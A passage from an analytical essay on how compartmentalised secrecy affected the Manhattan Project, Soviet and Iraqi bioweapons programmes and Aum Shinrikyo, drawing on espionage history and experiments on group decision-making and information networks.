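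Koval's safety job seems to have given him unusually wide access, because a radiation officer had to go wherever there was radiation. Most employees at Oak Ridge did not know what their own building produced. According to FBI files, Koval had a top-secret clearance, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says he had free access to the secret facilities at Dayton. Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval* quotes Arnold Kramish, a colleague who worked in a different laboratory at Oak Ridge, as saying that Koval "was one of the very few people who had access to the entire program", though "entire" is probably too strong, because Koval had no known access to the design work in New Mexico.

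At Dayton, Koval learned how the laboratory produced and purified polonium, and he passed this on along with safety procedures, according to *The Soviet spy who stole atomic secrets in Dayton* (Dayton Jewish Observer). His biographer Ann Hagedorn thinks the information probably helped Soviet scientists avoid dead ends (*How a Jewish spy infiltrated the U.S. atomic program*, St. Louis Jewish Light). The museum is similarly cautious, saying that Dayton "may have been" his most damaging post. Koval's job is a clear example of a role that crossed compartments. To confine him to one building, the Army would have had to train and clear separate officers for the others or leave the radiation there unchecked.

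Russell McNutt, an engineer who spied from a narrower post, worked in New York for Kellex, a contractor, and gave Soviet intelligence the design of a plant. Kellex offered to move him to Oak Ridge, where he would have had access to more scientific data, but he refused despite Soviet pleas, as Pruitt recounts for History.com. His handlers could not simply ask him for information from other compartments.

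Vetting did not identify Fuchs, Hall or Greenglass in time, although they all worked at a site that required a clearance from everyone. Army investigators concentrated on Oppenheimer, who had many Communist friends and relatives, and one of them advised in June 1943 that he might still be connected with the party. Groves cleared Oppenheimer anyway in July because he considered him "absolutely essential to the project". Most of the known spies acted from political conviction and had approached Soviet intelligence themselves. A shared ideology can therefore lead people in several compartments to leak secrets in the same period without planning it together.

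Fuchs, Greenglass and Hall did not know about one another. Soviet intelligence had its own compartments, but it made the mistake of using the same courier, Harry Gold, for both Fuchs and Greenglass. After Fuchs confessed, the FBI traced Gold, then Greenglass, and then Rosenberg. Hall had used a different courier, so Gold could not incriminate him. The FBI learned in the early 1950s what Hall had done, but the government never charged him.

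Until 1995, the public knew of only two Soviet spies who had stolen atomic secrets from Los Alamos, according to *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019), which identifies Oscar Seborer as a fourth. An informant told the FBI about him in 1955, after he had emigrated to the Soviet Union. Historians have still not identified some sources known only by code names, or the stranger who left a package of secret documents at the Soviet consulate in New York in the summer of 1944.

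### Did compartments delay the bomb?

The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartments had delayed the project by eighteen months. He said scientists failed to realise that they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs because "the two two's were in a different compartment". He also doubted that the policy worked as security, since important matters gradually leaked through anyway. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month and compared working under the security policy to attempting an extremely difficult job with "three hands tied behind your back".

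Some people who were less hostile to compartmentalisation also had concerns about it. Compton suggested in December 1942 that more senior people should be exempt from it altogether. Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, worried that the rules for exchange between Chicago and Los Alamos might be too strict. British officials thought the Americans had divided the work too finely to run it efficiently, and suspected that compartmentalisation was a convenient excuse for telling Britain less. James Franck, a physicist at Chicago, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had been right to be unrelenting about secrecy, but said the "stiff price" was wasted talent and lost time.

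Stanley Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, defends Groves by considering the project as a whole. Popular histories celebrate the scientists, above all those at Los Alamos, but Groves understood that their work, though crucial, was one of many components. The project also had to build enormous plants, find materials and coordinate contractors. A physicist who lost a month waiting for an answer from Chicago therefore delayed the bomb only if everything else would have been ready sooner.

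This is a good reply to many of the complaints, but a weaker one to Szilard's example. As Wellerstein points out, producing the uranium and plutonium was most of the work of making a bomb. If it had been clear earlier that enough uranium-235 could be obtained, the government could have started building the plants sooner and brought the whole schedule forward. If Szilard was right about the full eighteen months, the first bomb would have been ready at the beginning of 1944, while Germany was still fighting.

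But his figure is a participant's estimate of what might have happened, given in testimony against a policy he detested. It holds only if the missing insight would have led promptly to a decision and industry could then have built the plants just as fast in an earlier year. It is also unclear how much of the delay he blamed on Groves, because compartments had been in force since 1940. Groves's claim that compartments made people more efficient is no better supported. His rule may have saved some people from distraction while keeping others from information they needed, and the net effect can't be worked out from the project's records.

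### What the use of the bomb revealed

After Hiroshima, compartments could no longer hide that the project existed or that a bomb was feasible. In the late 1940s many scientists argued that feasibility had been the only real secret. They reasoned that physicists in other countries could study the same laws of nature, and so could build a bomb once they knew it was possible.

Groves wanted to delay other countries rather than keep the bomb secret permanently. In Wellerstein's reconstruction, well-informed generals accepted that another country could eventually rediscover everything, but they wanted this to take more time and money. They thought the many industrial tricks behind the bomb would be laborious to reinvent. The two sides were therefore judging secrecy against different goals. Secrecy had clearly failed to keep the bomb an American monopoly, but it might still have succeeded if a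 delay of a year or two was worth having.

What the government chose to publish in August 1945 fits the second view. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, by the physicist Henry Smyth, described the project's administrative history as well as its science, including the reorganisation of December 1941 and the decisions behind it. Readers could learn how the parts of the project fitted together, which the Army had kept from most of the project's workers for three years. The detailed designs and much of the industrial know-how stayed secret, at least officially.

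### Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union

Germany and Japan heard rumours of an American bomb project but never penetrated it. German physicists suspected that Britain or the United States had a project under way, but the Department of Energy finds that they learned nothing more. The article reproduced by Batvinis mentions five German spies caught before they could steal atomic secrets, but the National Counterintelligence Center says project leaders discovered no Axis espionage against the project during the war.

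Compartments only partly explain why German intelligence failed. The FBI quickly caught most German agents in the United States, so few got far enough for an internal boundary to stop them. Germany also lacked the large number of educated sympathisers, already in sensitive jobs, who made Soviet espionage so effective. The German failure is therefore evidence that the project was hard for outsiders to enter, but much weaker evidence of how well it was protected from its own staff.

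The Soviet Union knew of British and American interest in a bomb by September 1941, almost a year before the Army set up its project. Its first source was probably John Cairncross, private secretary to a British official, although he later denied it. In April 1942 Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, wrote to Stalin about the danger after noticing that British and American papers on fission had suddenly stopped appearing. This is an example of Bostrom's attention hazard, because an observer could tell from the secrecy itself where to look. Groves had a similar worry in 1943, and agreed only reluctantly when censors proposed to send every American editor and broadcaster a list of subjects to avoid, including plutonium, uranium and atomic energy.

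By the end of the war, Soviet intelligence had much of the bomb's design. The first Soviet device, tested in August 1949, was virtually identical to the one the Americans had tested in July 1945. The Department of Energy estimates that espionage probably brought the Soviet test forward by at least twelve to eighteen months. Wellerstein is more reluctant to put a number on the time saved, because Soviet scientists repeated all the work themselves. Spies gave them less help with producing uranium and plutonium than with the design. Koval, McNutt and others passed on some details of the plants, but Soviet engineers had to work out most of the processes themselves.

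## What did compartments do to the Soviet, Iraqi and Aum Shinrikyo weapons programmes?

In 1972 the Soviet Union became one of the first members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. It therefore had to hide its biological weapons indefinitely, whereas General Groves had to hide the atomic bomb only until the Army used it. A classified decree had launched the modern Soviet programme in 1971, and another in 1973 created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that ran most of the sites. According to *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025), the programme employed about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians at 40 to 50 facilities. About 30,000 of them worked for Biopreparat, 15,000 for the Ministry of Defence and 10,000 for the Ministry of Agriculture.

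Smithson visited 16 of these facilities and interviewed more than a hundred of the scientists, but most of what outsiders know comes from the civilian side. The official documents are still secret. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, adds that none of the military officers who ran the programme has spoken about it, except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. The military institutes may therefore have had somewhat different rules from those Biopreparat's staff remember.

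### Four levels of access

A few scientists were told from the start that the programme had a military purpose. Most took what looked like an ordinary research job, such as studying how a bacterium causes disease, and at this first level nobody told them about that purpose.

The best of them reached a second level, where they learned that they had joined an ultra-secret weapons programme. Their managers assured them that their research would serve only to defend the country against an aggressive American programme. At the third level, the managers admitted that the work was offensive and gave an overview of some of the projects. Scientists at the fourth level learned about specific weapons and some of the connections between them. Everyone signed a secrecy pledge at each level, and few people ever knew everything that went on even in their own institute.

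The Soviet cover story misled scientists about why they were doing the work, whereas the one at Oak Ridge had misled workers about what their plant made. The Soviet story was hard to disprove from inside a compartment because defensive and offensive research begin with many of the same experiments, and the later stages that would have revealed the purpose took place elsewhere. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but a Soviet scientist who read this in a newspaper had no way to check it. By the time he heard the truth, he had already contributed to the programme and had good pay and access to special shops. Smithson found that many scientists had moral objections to the work but felt they could not leave without extreme consequences.

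Managers also told newcomers not to interact with scientists in neighbouring laboratories. This kept them from comparing notes, which might have revealed what their experiments had in common. But the newcomers found the rule odd, because scientists normally discuss their work all the time, and they noticed unusual security at nearby buildings. Many began to suspect that they were working on weapons, though they did not dare say so. One was sick within minutes of being read in to the second level.

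In Smithson's account, only top staff could get information about the whole Soviet programme. One of them was Ken Alibek, a military doctor who became deputy director of Biopreparat. According to Zilinskas, though, even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about the highest-level decisions, made by the Communist Party leadership and the General Staff. However, military scientists sometimes told their civilian colleagues about plans and results while working or relaxing together. Historians know some of the programme's early history only because of these conversations.

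### Cover stories and isolation

Many Biopreparat sites also made veterinary and pharmaceutical products, some of them for export, which gave them an innocent reason to own their equipment. Official directives referred to biological weapons as "special problems". Each participating ministry kept the work in separate offices with their own planning committees. The Ministry of Justice had special courts, judges and lawyers for the programme, so that legal disputes would not involve outsiders.

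The Soviet weapons scientists lived in remote closed cities that did not appear on maps. The KGB, the state security service, guarded the facilities and spied constantly on the staff, and only a handful of the most trusted scientists could travel abroad. Censors reviewed everything before publication, and the law did not protect whistleblowers. Even someone who knew a great deal and wanted to reveal it would therefore have struggled to find anyone to tell.

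### How long the secret held

No high-level insider escaped until October 1989, sixteen years after the founding of Biopreparat. Most of the 65,000 people in the programme did not know its secret, and the programme took years to reach that size. If all 65,000 had known the secret from the start, it would have had only about a 2% chance of lasting that long, even at the lowest leak rate that Grimes derived from exposed scandals. The Soviet leak rate was probably lower still, since Soviet employees faced harsher punishment than Americans and had no free press. Compartments reduced the number of people who could reveal the programme, and the police state made each of them less likely to try, but the sixteen years alone cannot show which mattered more.

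The Soviet programme was never completely secret, either. By the 1980s American intelligence agencies had linked at least seven military facilities to it and identified the council that supervised it, using satellite images, intercepted communications, informants and the published work of Soviet scientists. In 1982 the American government publicly questioned the Soviet explanation for the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk. But Doug MacEachin, the CIA's head of arms control, said the agencies' estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they had gone beyond the evidence too often.

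Scholars still disagree about how much the United States knew about the Soviet biological weapons programme. Frank Smith claims in a book that the country was aware of the programme throughout the Cold War. In her review of the book, *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (Arms Control Association, 2015), Kavita Berger objects that very little was known between 1972 and 1989, and that Smith leaves out the debate that cast doubt on the intelligence about Sverdlovsk. American officials had reason to suspect that a programme existed, but they had no reliable picture of its size or methods, which makes the two views easier to reconcile.

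Other factors besides compartments helped keep the Soviet biological weapons programme secret. Its facilities were scattered across a vast country, and a biological weapons plant can look like any other industrial building from the air. British and American officials also tended to doubt the evidence they had, because they assumed that a state with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones.

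Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989, directed a research institute in Leningrad. He was senior enough to know that the programme existed and what it was for, and his account showed that the British and American assumption was wrong. Alibek, who defected in 1992, could describe far more than one institute. He told the CIA in great detail about the programme's genetic research, production capacity, mobilisation plans and military doctrine. The CIA and the Department of Defense thought he exaggerated the quantities, though American visitors to one production site found its capacity astonishing. If Zilinskas is right about clearances, neither man knew directly why Soviet leaders had started the programme.

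Pasechnik's defection did not end the Soviet programme. The Soviet leadership agreed to invite British and American experts, but only to facilities it had first cleared of evidence. Staff memorised cover stories, and Mikhail Gorbachev ordered weapons work to resume after the visits. The experts still saw equipment and buildings that did not fit the explanations they were given. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the violation only in January 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and then promised to close the programme and cut its budget. Hagen's objection to treating any single leak as exposure applies here too, even though this leaker was an institute director and two governments believed him.

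### Did compartments make the scientists less effective?

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues that secrecy damages covert weapons programmes by restricting the spread of knowledge. She developed the argument in a 2014 book with the same title, based partly on interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists.

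Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that biological weapons work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, because living organisms are fragile and behave unpredictably. Compartments separate the people who have this knowledge from those who need to learn it. A team may spend months on a problem that another team has already solved, without being allowed to know that the other team exists. The damage is worst when one group takes over another's work, because the newcomers have the most questions and the rules forbid them to ask. She found that the Soviet authorities had deliberately avoided creating links between parts of their programme, which caused serious trouble when laboratory work moved towards production.

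Soviet scientists told Nolan (*Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development*, 2016) that they had little contact with colleagues even inside their own laboratories, that some of them falsified results to protect themselves or their projects, and that others followed orders they knew would fail. They said results improved when the government relaxed the rules in selected cases to get a particular innovation or more output. One former director said he had shielded his facility from political pressure and let his scientists solve problems together.

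By contrast, scientists in the American programme, which ended in 1969, could for most of its life talk to colleagues in their own institutions, at other military laboratories, in allied countries, at universities and in private companies. According to Berger's review for the Arms Control Association, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes this openness to the period, since no treaty yet banned the development of biological weapons. The Americans did not have to hide the programme's existence, although they still had secrets to protect.

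Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, that leading virologists recruited to a new Soviet institute in the 1970s needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with trainers from another facility. American veterans told her that they had needed about two decades to feel that they understood the agents they were working with. These figures are good evidence that the skill is hard to acquire, but weaker evidence against compartments. The Soviet newcomers learned faster than the Americans because somebody had already done the work and was allowed to teach them, while the Americans had started from nothing.

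### Other explanations for the Soviet failures

Soviet biology was weak for reasons that had little to do with compartments. Trofim Lysenko, an agricultural scientist backed by Stalin, rejected genetics and used his political connections to crush his opponents. Smithson says Lysenko's influence severely damaged the life sciences for decades, including inside the weapons programme. Stalin's purges had already killed or imprisoned many of the early military biologists. Zilinskas describes Soviet bioscience as still inferior around 1970, when scientists appealed to military needs to bring genetic engineering into the country. So for some of them, a secret weapons programme made it possible to do modern biology.

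Central planning also led workers throughout the Soviet economy to falsify production records to meet unrealistic targets, and unsurprisingly, weapons scientists falsified results too. Compartments may have made this easier, since fewer colleagues could check a result, but they did not create the incentive.

Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems. Lysenko's legacy and central planning may explain why Soviet scientists started behind, but they do not explain why the same scientists did better when they could talk more freely. However, the government relaxed the rules for work it badly wanted, and probably gave that work more money and better people, which could also explain the better results.

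Nolan notes that the American programme was also over-classified in its early years and had problems similar to those the Soviet programme had later. This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, because the United States had neither Lysenko nor a planned economy. But the American programme was also inexperienced at the time, and beginners would have made many mistakes under any rules.

An organisation can let its scientists talk freely and still fail to coordinate them. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a collection of reviews of the book, the sociologist Lynn Eden describes the American programme as anaemic, poorly coordinated, repeatedly reorganised and low in priority. Another reviewer, Philip Egert, points out that it never produced a weapon that suited the armed forces. Both the American and Soviet programmes suffered delays and failures when they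 moved work from one site or team to another. According to Berger, the Soviet programme was better at turning research into products because it had people who connected the two, whom American facilities often lacked.

### How did such a badly organised programme achieve anything?

The Soviet programme did produce weapons, and the political scientist Jacques Hymans, in the same collection, asks how it could have done so if its structure was really the opposite of what good science requires. He suggests that its enormous size and fragmentation may have helped, because Moscow could not supervise everyone closely and some scientists therefore had room to work. He contrasts them with the scientists in Iraq's much smaller programme, who could not escape Saddam Hussein's scrutiny.

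Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects this explanation in her reply to Eden and colleagues. She says Soviet scientists were far from autonomous, because the KGB, the Communist Party and the state-controlled trade unions had representatives in every facility. She credits the successes to a few facility directors and politicians who overcame the system's faults. Their methods did not spread to other sites because the programme was so fragmented. She also points to South Africa, where the director of the biological programme had complete freedom from political and military control and used it to enrich himself.

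Her reply does not fully answer Hymans's suggestion. A director needs some distance from Moscow to protect his staff from it, and fragmentation may have provided that distance even though it also kept other sites from learning from him. The South African case shows that autonomy is not enough for good science, but Hymans's suggestion does not depend on autonomy being enough.

Researchers also disagree about how badly the Soviet programme failed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that by the 1960s it had achieved about as much as the American programme, despite starting twenty years earlier. That period is a poor test of compartments because it includes Stalin's purges and much of the time when Lysenko dominated Soviet biology. She adds that the programme produced no weapons based on genetically engineered agents in its last two decades, despite a huge increase in resources. Smithson reports that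 some engineered agents did reach weapons, and that the most novel ones did not go into production because the economy collapsed in 1991 and funding ran out. If Smithson is right, compartments may have slowed the programme less than Ben Ouagrham-Gormley believes.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley treats compartments as one cause among several. She argues that secrecy, political interference, poor management and economic weakness made one another worse. When another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, asked for a table comparing all the programmes on each factor, she replied that it might oversimplify these interactions. Her answer is reasonable, but it means that nobody can say what share of the delay compartments caused. The case that they did some harm is fairly strong, because it rests on a plausible mechanism, the testimony of people who worked under the rules, and improvements when the rules were relaxed.

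### Whom did Iraq's leaders consult?

Iraq's biological weapons programme employed roughly 500 people, less than 1 per cent as many as the Soviet programme. A few people made the important decisions. Hussein Kamal, Saddam's son-in-law, chose the agents and the means of delivery. Rihab Taha, a microbiologist with a British doctorate, led the research. She reported to a manager who worked closely with Kamal, but also briefed Saddam directly on important matters.

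Iraqi scientists competed for favour by proposing projects to officials who may not have understood them. The leadership accepted one proposal that later bewildered United Nations inspectors because its intended harm could take decades to appear. The programme had attracted top graduates in the 1970s with offers of foreign study, but by the mid-1980s loyalty to the ruling Ba'ath Party counted for more than technical skill.

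The armed forces seem to have had little say either. According to Smithson, the Ministry of Defence was apparently meant to use the weapons but did not actively supervise their development. The commander of Iraq's missile force thought the biological missiles were weapons of terror with no military value. Kamal ordered rushed production in 1990, and inspectors later concluded that Iraq was still years away from mastering the technology. Earlier criticism from military users and independent scientists might have exposed the weaknesses in time to correct them.

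Need-to-know rules were only part of the reason such criticism was rare. Saddam gave several security organisations overlapping duties, which left officials unsure whether they had made a mistake that could get them killed. To challenge a flawed plan, a scientist must be allowed to see it and be willing to tell a superior that it is wrong. Removing every compartment in Iraq would have let scientists see the plans, but it would not have made them more willing to criticise them.

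After the Gulf War of 1991, Kamal directed a large effort to hide what remained of the programme. That summer Taha made its scientists sign a document accepting that they would be executed if they revealed how far the work had gone. In 1995 inspectors confronted Iraq with evidence, and it admitted that it had produced biological agents. That August Kamal, who had run the programme, fled to Jordan with some of the secrets of Iraq's weapons programmes. He was a more damaging insider than any of the scientists, who each knew only a part of the work.

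### Why Aum Shinrikyo failed

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious cult that released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had also tried and failed to develop working biological weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes its staff as novices with a general scientific education but no practical experience of this work. She thinks the group operated more like a state than most terrorist groups do, because it had money and, for years, a stable base.

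Aum Shinrikyo's need for secrecy damaged what expertise it had. Egert recounts in his review that when Aum moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons, it lost tacit knowledge and its work suffered. A group that needs secrecy also has difficulty consulting specialists, since a useful question may reveal what it is trying to do. A state can order experts from one secret institute to train another, as the Soviet government did, but Aum had no second institute to draw on.

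Hierarchy made it harder for leaders to find out what was going wrong. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that people in the Soviet and Iraqi programmes and in Aum all reported false results or invented data to please their superiors and avoid punishment. Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, speculated that American statements that biological weapons were easy to make were meant to trick terrorists into pursuing them. He may have been making excuses, but a leader who hears only from frightened subordinates and cannot safely ask anyone else has no good way to tell whether a task is impossible or his staff are incompetent.

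Egert attributes the failures in Iraq and South Africa to features he considers common to covert programmes. These programmes chose people for loyalty, let fear influence decisions, organised themselves to avoid detection and had leaders who misunderstood the science. He thinks these weaknesses were even greater in Aum because it had no state behind it. Hymans warns against treating a cult, the Iraqi regime and the Soviet bureaucracy as if they were managed the same way. This matters especially for compartments, because Aum might have failed through inexperience alone, even if its members had shared everything they knew.

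### Harder to find, but worse at the work

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections to verify that its members comply, and critics complain that it has merely driven weapons programmes underground, where they are harder to detect. In her reply to Eden and colleagues, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agrees, but argues that hiding also pushes a programme towards worse organisation and bad science. A ban can therefore slow the development of weapons even when it fails to reveal who is developing them.

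Montgomery asked whether other countries should then leave such programmes alone and let them waste their resources. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this would be dangerous. Biological weapons are difficult but not impossible to make, and leaving a programme undisturbed would give its staff the stability they need to learn. American intelligence also has a poor record of judging how far such programmes have got, so officials could not be confident that one was failing. A programme can also be dangerous without producing a good weapon. Hymans points out that the Sverdlovsk release might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown the other way.

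Her book also recommends exploiting this weakness. Foreign governments could use the threat of inspections, or a programme's fear of an informer, to make its managers divide the work into smaller pieces and restrict contact between the people doing it. If her theory is right, the scientists would then learn more slowly. But fewer of them would know enough to expose the programme, which would make another defector as valuable to Western governments as Pasechnik or Alibek less likely.

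## What does divided knowledge cost in solving problems?

Histories of weapons programmes cannot show how much compartmentalisation impaired problem-solving, because purges, fear and bad planning also did damage. Psychologists can isolate the effect of dividing knowledge by randomly assigning who knows what, but their tasks are short and artificial, and most of their participants are students.

### Hidden profiles

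In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. They wrote 16 facts about each candidate, which other students rated as good, bad or neutral. Candidate A had eight good facts, four bad and four neutral. B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral, so A was the best choice for anyone who knew all the facts.

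In some groups, every member read all 48 facts. In others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, and no two members had the same two. Each also read all four of B's good points but only one of his bad ones. Every student therefore had reason to prefer B, but together the group had all the facts and could have worked out that A was better. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Stasser and Titus also tried a version in which two members' facts favoured B and the other two members' facts favoured C, because they expected disagreement to bring out more information.

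The students read their descriptions, handed them back and then talked from memory. The instructions warned them that other members might have facts they lacked.

| What members had read | Preferred A before discussion | Preferred A afterwards | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the facts | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Partial facts favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Partial facts, half favouring B and half C | 21% | 17% | 12% |

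Discussion did not correct the bias. Where the partial facts favoured B, his support rose from 61% to 75%. Disagreement did not help either. Only seven of the 38 groups with partial facts chose A, and all seven started with at least two members who preferred him. After the discussion, students with partial facts remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had read beforehand. They did not remember significantly more of his bad points, which their colleagues could have told them.

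Part of the explanation is that a fact known to more people has more chances to be mentioned. Suppose that anyone who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. In a group of four, a fact known to one member then comes up 30% of the time, but a fact known to all four comes up 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, of the time. This is the same formula that gave the risk of a leak. The imbalance is worse in a bigger meeting. With eight people, a fact they all know comes up 94% of the time, while the figure for a fact known to one person is still 30%.

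Stasser and Titus add that people tend to argue for the option they already prefer. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* offers another explanation, that people fail to discount repetition. An argument sounds stronger when three colleagues make it than when one does, even if all three read it on the same sheet of paper.

Many later experiments have confirmed the effect. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined the results of 65 of them in 2012 and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. "Eight times less likely" is ambiguous. If it refers to odds, as it usually does in such analyses, a group with an 80% chance of success when fully informed would have a 33% chance with a hidden profile. If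 it refers to probabilities, the chance would be 10%. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, the probability fell by a factor of about four and a half.

The experimenters deliberately divided the facts unevenly, so these figures cannot be used to estimate how much an ordinary compartment harms decisions. If they had spread the good and bad points evenly, each member would have seen roughly the true balance, and the group could have chosen A without exchanging anything. Dividing knowledge harms a decision most when everyone knows the case for an option but the objections are scattered among them. A read-in could easily create this pattern. In the invented vaccine laboratory, the briefing might tell everyone why the project is promising, while only the technician knows which batches fail and only the safety officer knows what the ventilation cannot handle.

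Groups make better decisions when they discuss the facts that only some members hold. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had won a nomination for a teaching award. Decision quality depended only on how much unshared information they discussed, and talking more about what everyone knew made no difference. Whether members know each other also seems to matter. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, gave groups of three a crime to solve. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when members held different ones, because they pooled their clues. So a rule like the Soviet one against mixing with neighbouring laboratories may keep causing harm after managers relax it, since the scientists who then meet will be strangers.

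### Who may talk to whom

Members of these groups could say anything to anyone in the room, but other experiments restricted who could communicate with whom. Around 1950, Alex Bavelas and Harold Leavitt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave each of five people part of the information needed to solve a problem. In one arrangement, a star, four people could communicate only with the fifth, at the centre. In another, everyone could communicate with everyone else. The star worked better because the person at the centre received all the information and could send it back out. Later work suggested that this advantage might depend on how hard the problem was, but in 1960 Mauk Mulder found that it held for both simple and difficult problems once the group had settled into a centralised way of making decisions.

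*Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) suggests that an unusual rule explains this result. The early participants could use only one link at a time, so nobody in the open network could be sure who had received what. In most organisations, people can address a whole meeting at once. The star also has a drawback for a laboratory with secrets, because the person at its centre works across compartments.

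For their own experiment, Shore and colleagues adapted a game from the US Department of Defense in which 16 people try to predict who will carry out a fictional terrorist attack, what the target is, and where and when it will happen. Players had 25 minutes. They could search a database of about 70 to 80 clues once a minute, pass clues to the people they were linked to, and see those people's current answers. Each answer earned money for every minute it was correct, but players did not learn during the game whether they were right. The analysis covered 51 games and 352 people.

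Shore and colleagues compared four networks. The first had four teams of four, with everyone in a team linked to everyone else in it and a few links between teams. The second arranged the same kind of teams in a hierarchy. The third replaced some of the links within teams with shortcuts across the network. The fourth was a ring in which each person was linked to only two neighbours.

The close-knit teams were better at finding facts because their members knew what colleagues had already found and wasted less effort, though they did not search more often. In the statistical model, the network of four teams needed about 4.0 searches for each distinct fact, compared with about 4.8 for the ring. The same closeness made people worse at exploring solutions, because they copied each other's answers more, and those who copied were more likely to copy a wrong one. The network of four teams produced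 about 35 different answers per game, about six fewer than either the ring or the network with shortcuts.

In this game, the advantage in finding facts mattered more. The network of four teams earned about $3.92 a minute in the model's baseline case. The ring earned 66 cents less, and the network with shortcuts earned 36 cents less. The hierarchy's earnings did not differ significantly from those of the four teams. Shore and colleagues warn that other problems might reward a variety of solutions more.

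The best network looks rather like a compartmentalised organisation, with small teams and few connections between them, but those connections were completely open. When players shared a clue, they typically sent it to everyone they could reach, and nobody had to justify asking for one. None of the four networks cut a team off from the rest, so the experiment cannot show how much a closed compartment would impair problem-solving. It does suggest that a small team can work well if its members share everything and a few people can pass facts in and out.

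Shore and colleagues also suggest that people gathering information should share their raw facts but keep their theories to themselves, so that nobody settles on an answer too early. Under secrecy rules, people tend to share conclusions and withhold facts. An intelligence tearline, for example, keeps a report's judgements but may leave out the details a reader needs to form different ones.

### When separation helps

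Some kinds of separation make groups more inventive. In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated networks of problem-solvers and found that well-connected networks did better at first because good solutions spread quickly, but poorly connected networks did better in the long run because their members kept trying different approaches. Brackbill and Centola tested this idea in competitions for data scientists and found that groups whose networks spread information less efficiently found better solutions (*Impact of network structure on collective learning*, 2020).

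The evidence is mixed. *The Benefits of Network Centralization for Collective Intelligence in Exploration/Exploitation Problems* (Shore, Bernstein and Jang, 2019) reports an experiment with 1,620 people and seven networks on problems where a group has to abandon a poor solution for a very different one. It found advantages in centralised networks, which spread information well.

In Brackbill and Centola's competitions, separation helped because several people worked on the same problem independently. Compartments usually give people different parts of a problem instead. An organisation can get independent attempts without secrecy by asking two teams to work apart and then compare results. Compartments often prevent that comparison, as they did in the Soviet weapons programme.

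Ethan Bernstein's field experiment, *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), more directly challenges the view that openness helps. At a huge mobile phone factory in China, managers could see every production line. The workers had invented better ways of doing their jobs but hid them whenever someone was watching, which took effort and slowed them down. When curtains screened some of the lines from view, output on those lines rose by about 10 to 15 per cent. Bernstein concluded that privacy let workers experiment, improve their methods and avoid distractions.

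This is perhaps the best support for General Groves's belief that compartments helped people "stick to their knitting". But the curtain kept observers out without taking any information away from the workers, who could still see everything their own line was doing. A compartment also shields its members from colleagues in other teams, but security staff usually supervise them more. Bernstein's result therefore supports leaving a team alone, but gives little support for withholding facts the team could use.

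### Students and expert staff

Stasser and Titus's students had one meeting and no notes, whereas scientists in a laboratory work together for months and can look things up. But more time is not enough by itself. In the heart-rate study, which used groups of three to six, neither the length of the discussion nor the size of the group significantly affected performance.

A more important difference is that many technical questions have checkable answers. Stasser and Titus limited their theory to matters of judgement, where no agreed logic leads to a clearly correct answer. If a chemist mentions a missing step and the reaction then works, it hardly matters that nobody else had thought of it. Hidden profiles are more relevant to decisions such as which design to fund or whether to continue a project, where the group may never find out that it chose badly.

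Expert staff may also know that a compartment exists and whom to ask about it, whereas the students knew only that others might have different facts. Someone who needs a particular measurement from another compartment can request it, though they will have to wait and may be refused. Asking helps much less with facts whose importance becomes clear only when someone hears them. But if the compartment's existence is secret, the staff are worse off than the students, who could at least talk freely to everyone with a relevant fact.

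We can therefore reasonably expect divided knowledge to make expert groups' decisions worse too, though not necessarily by the same amount. Estimating how much worse requires evidence from people doing real technical work over years.

### Inventions under secrecy orders

Some of that evidence comes from American patents. In July 1940 Congress authorised the Patent Office to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm public safety or defence. An inventor who received a secrecy order could not publish the invention, patent it or appeal against the order, and from 1941 faced up to two years in prison for disclosing the invention. The office issued roughly 11,200 orders during the war, on about one in 25 applications. They covered many fields, including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. On 30 November 1945 the office cancelled nearly all of them, leaving fewer than 800 in force,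 most of them on nuclear energy.

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this episode to study how secrecy affects later invention. He found 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives. Of these, 6,353 had become patents by 1979, excluding those from the Manhattan Project, which he left out because most stayed secret after 1945.

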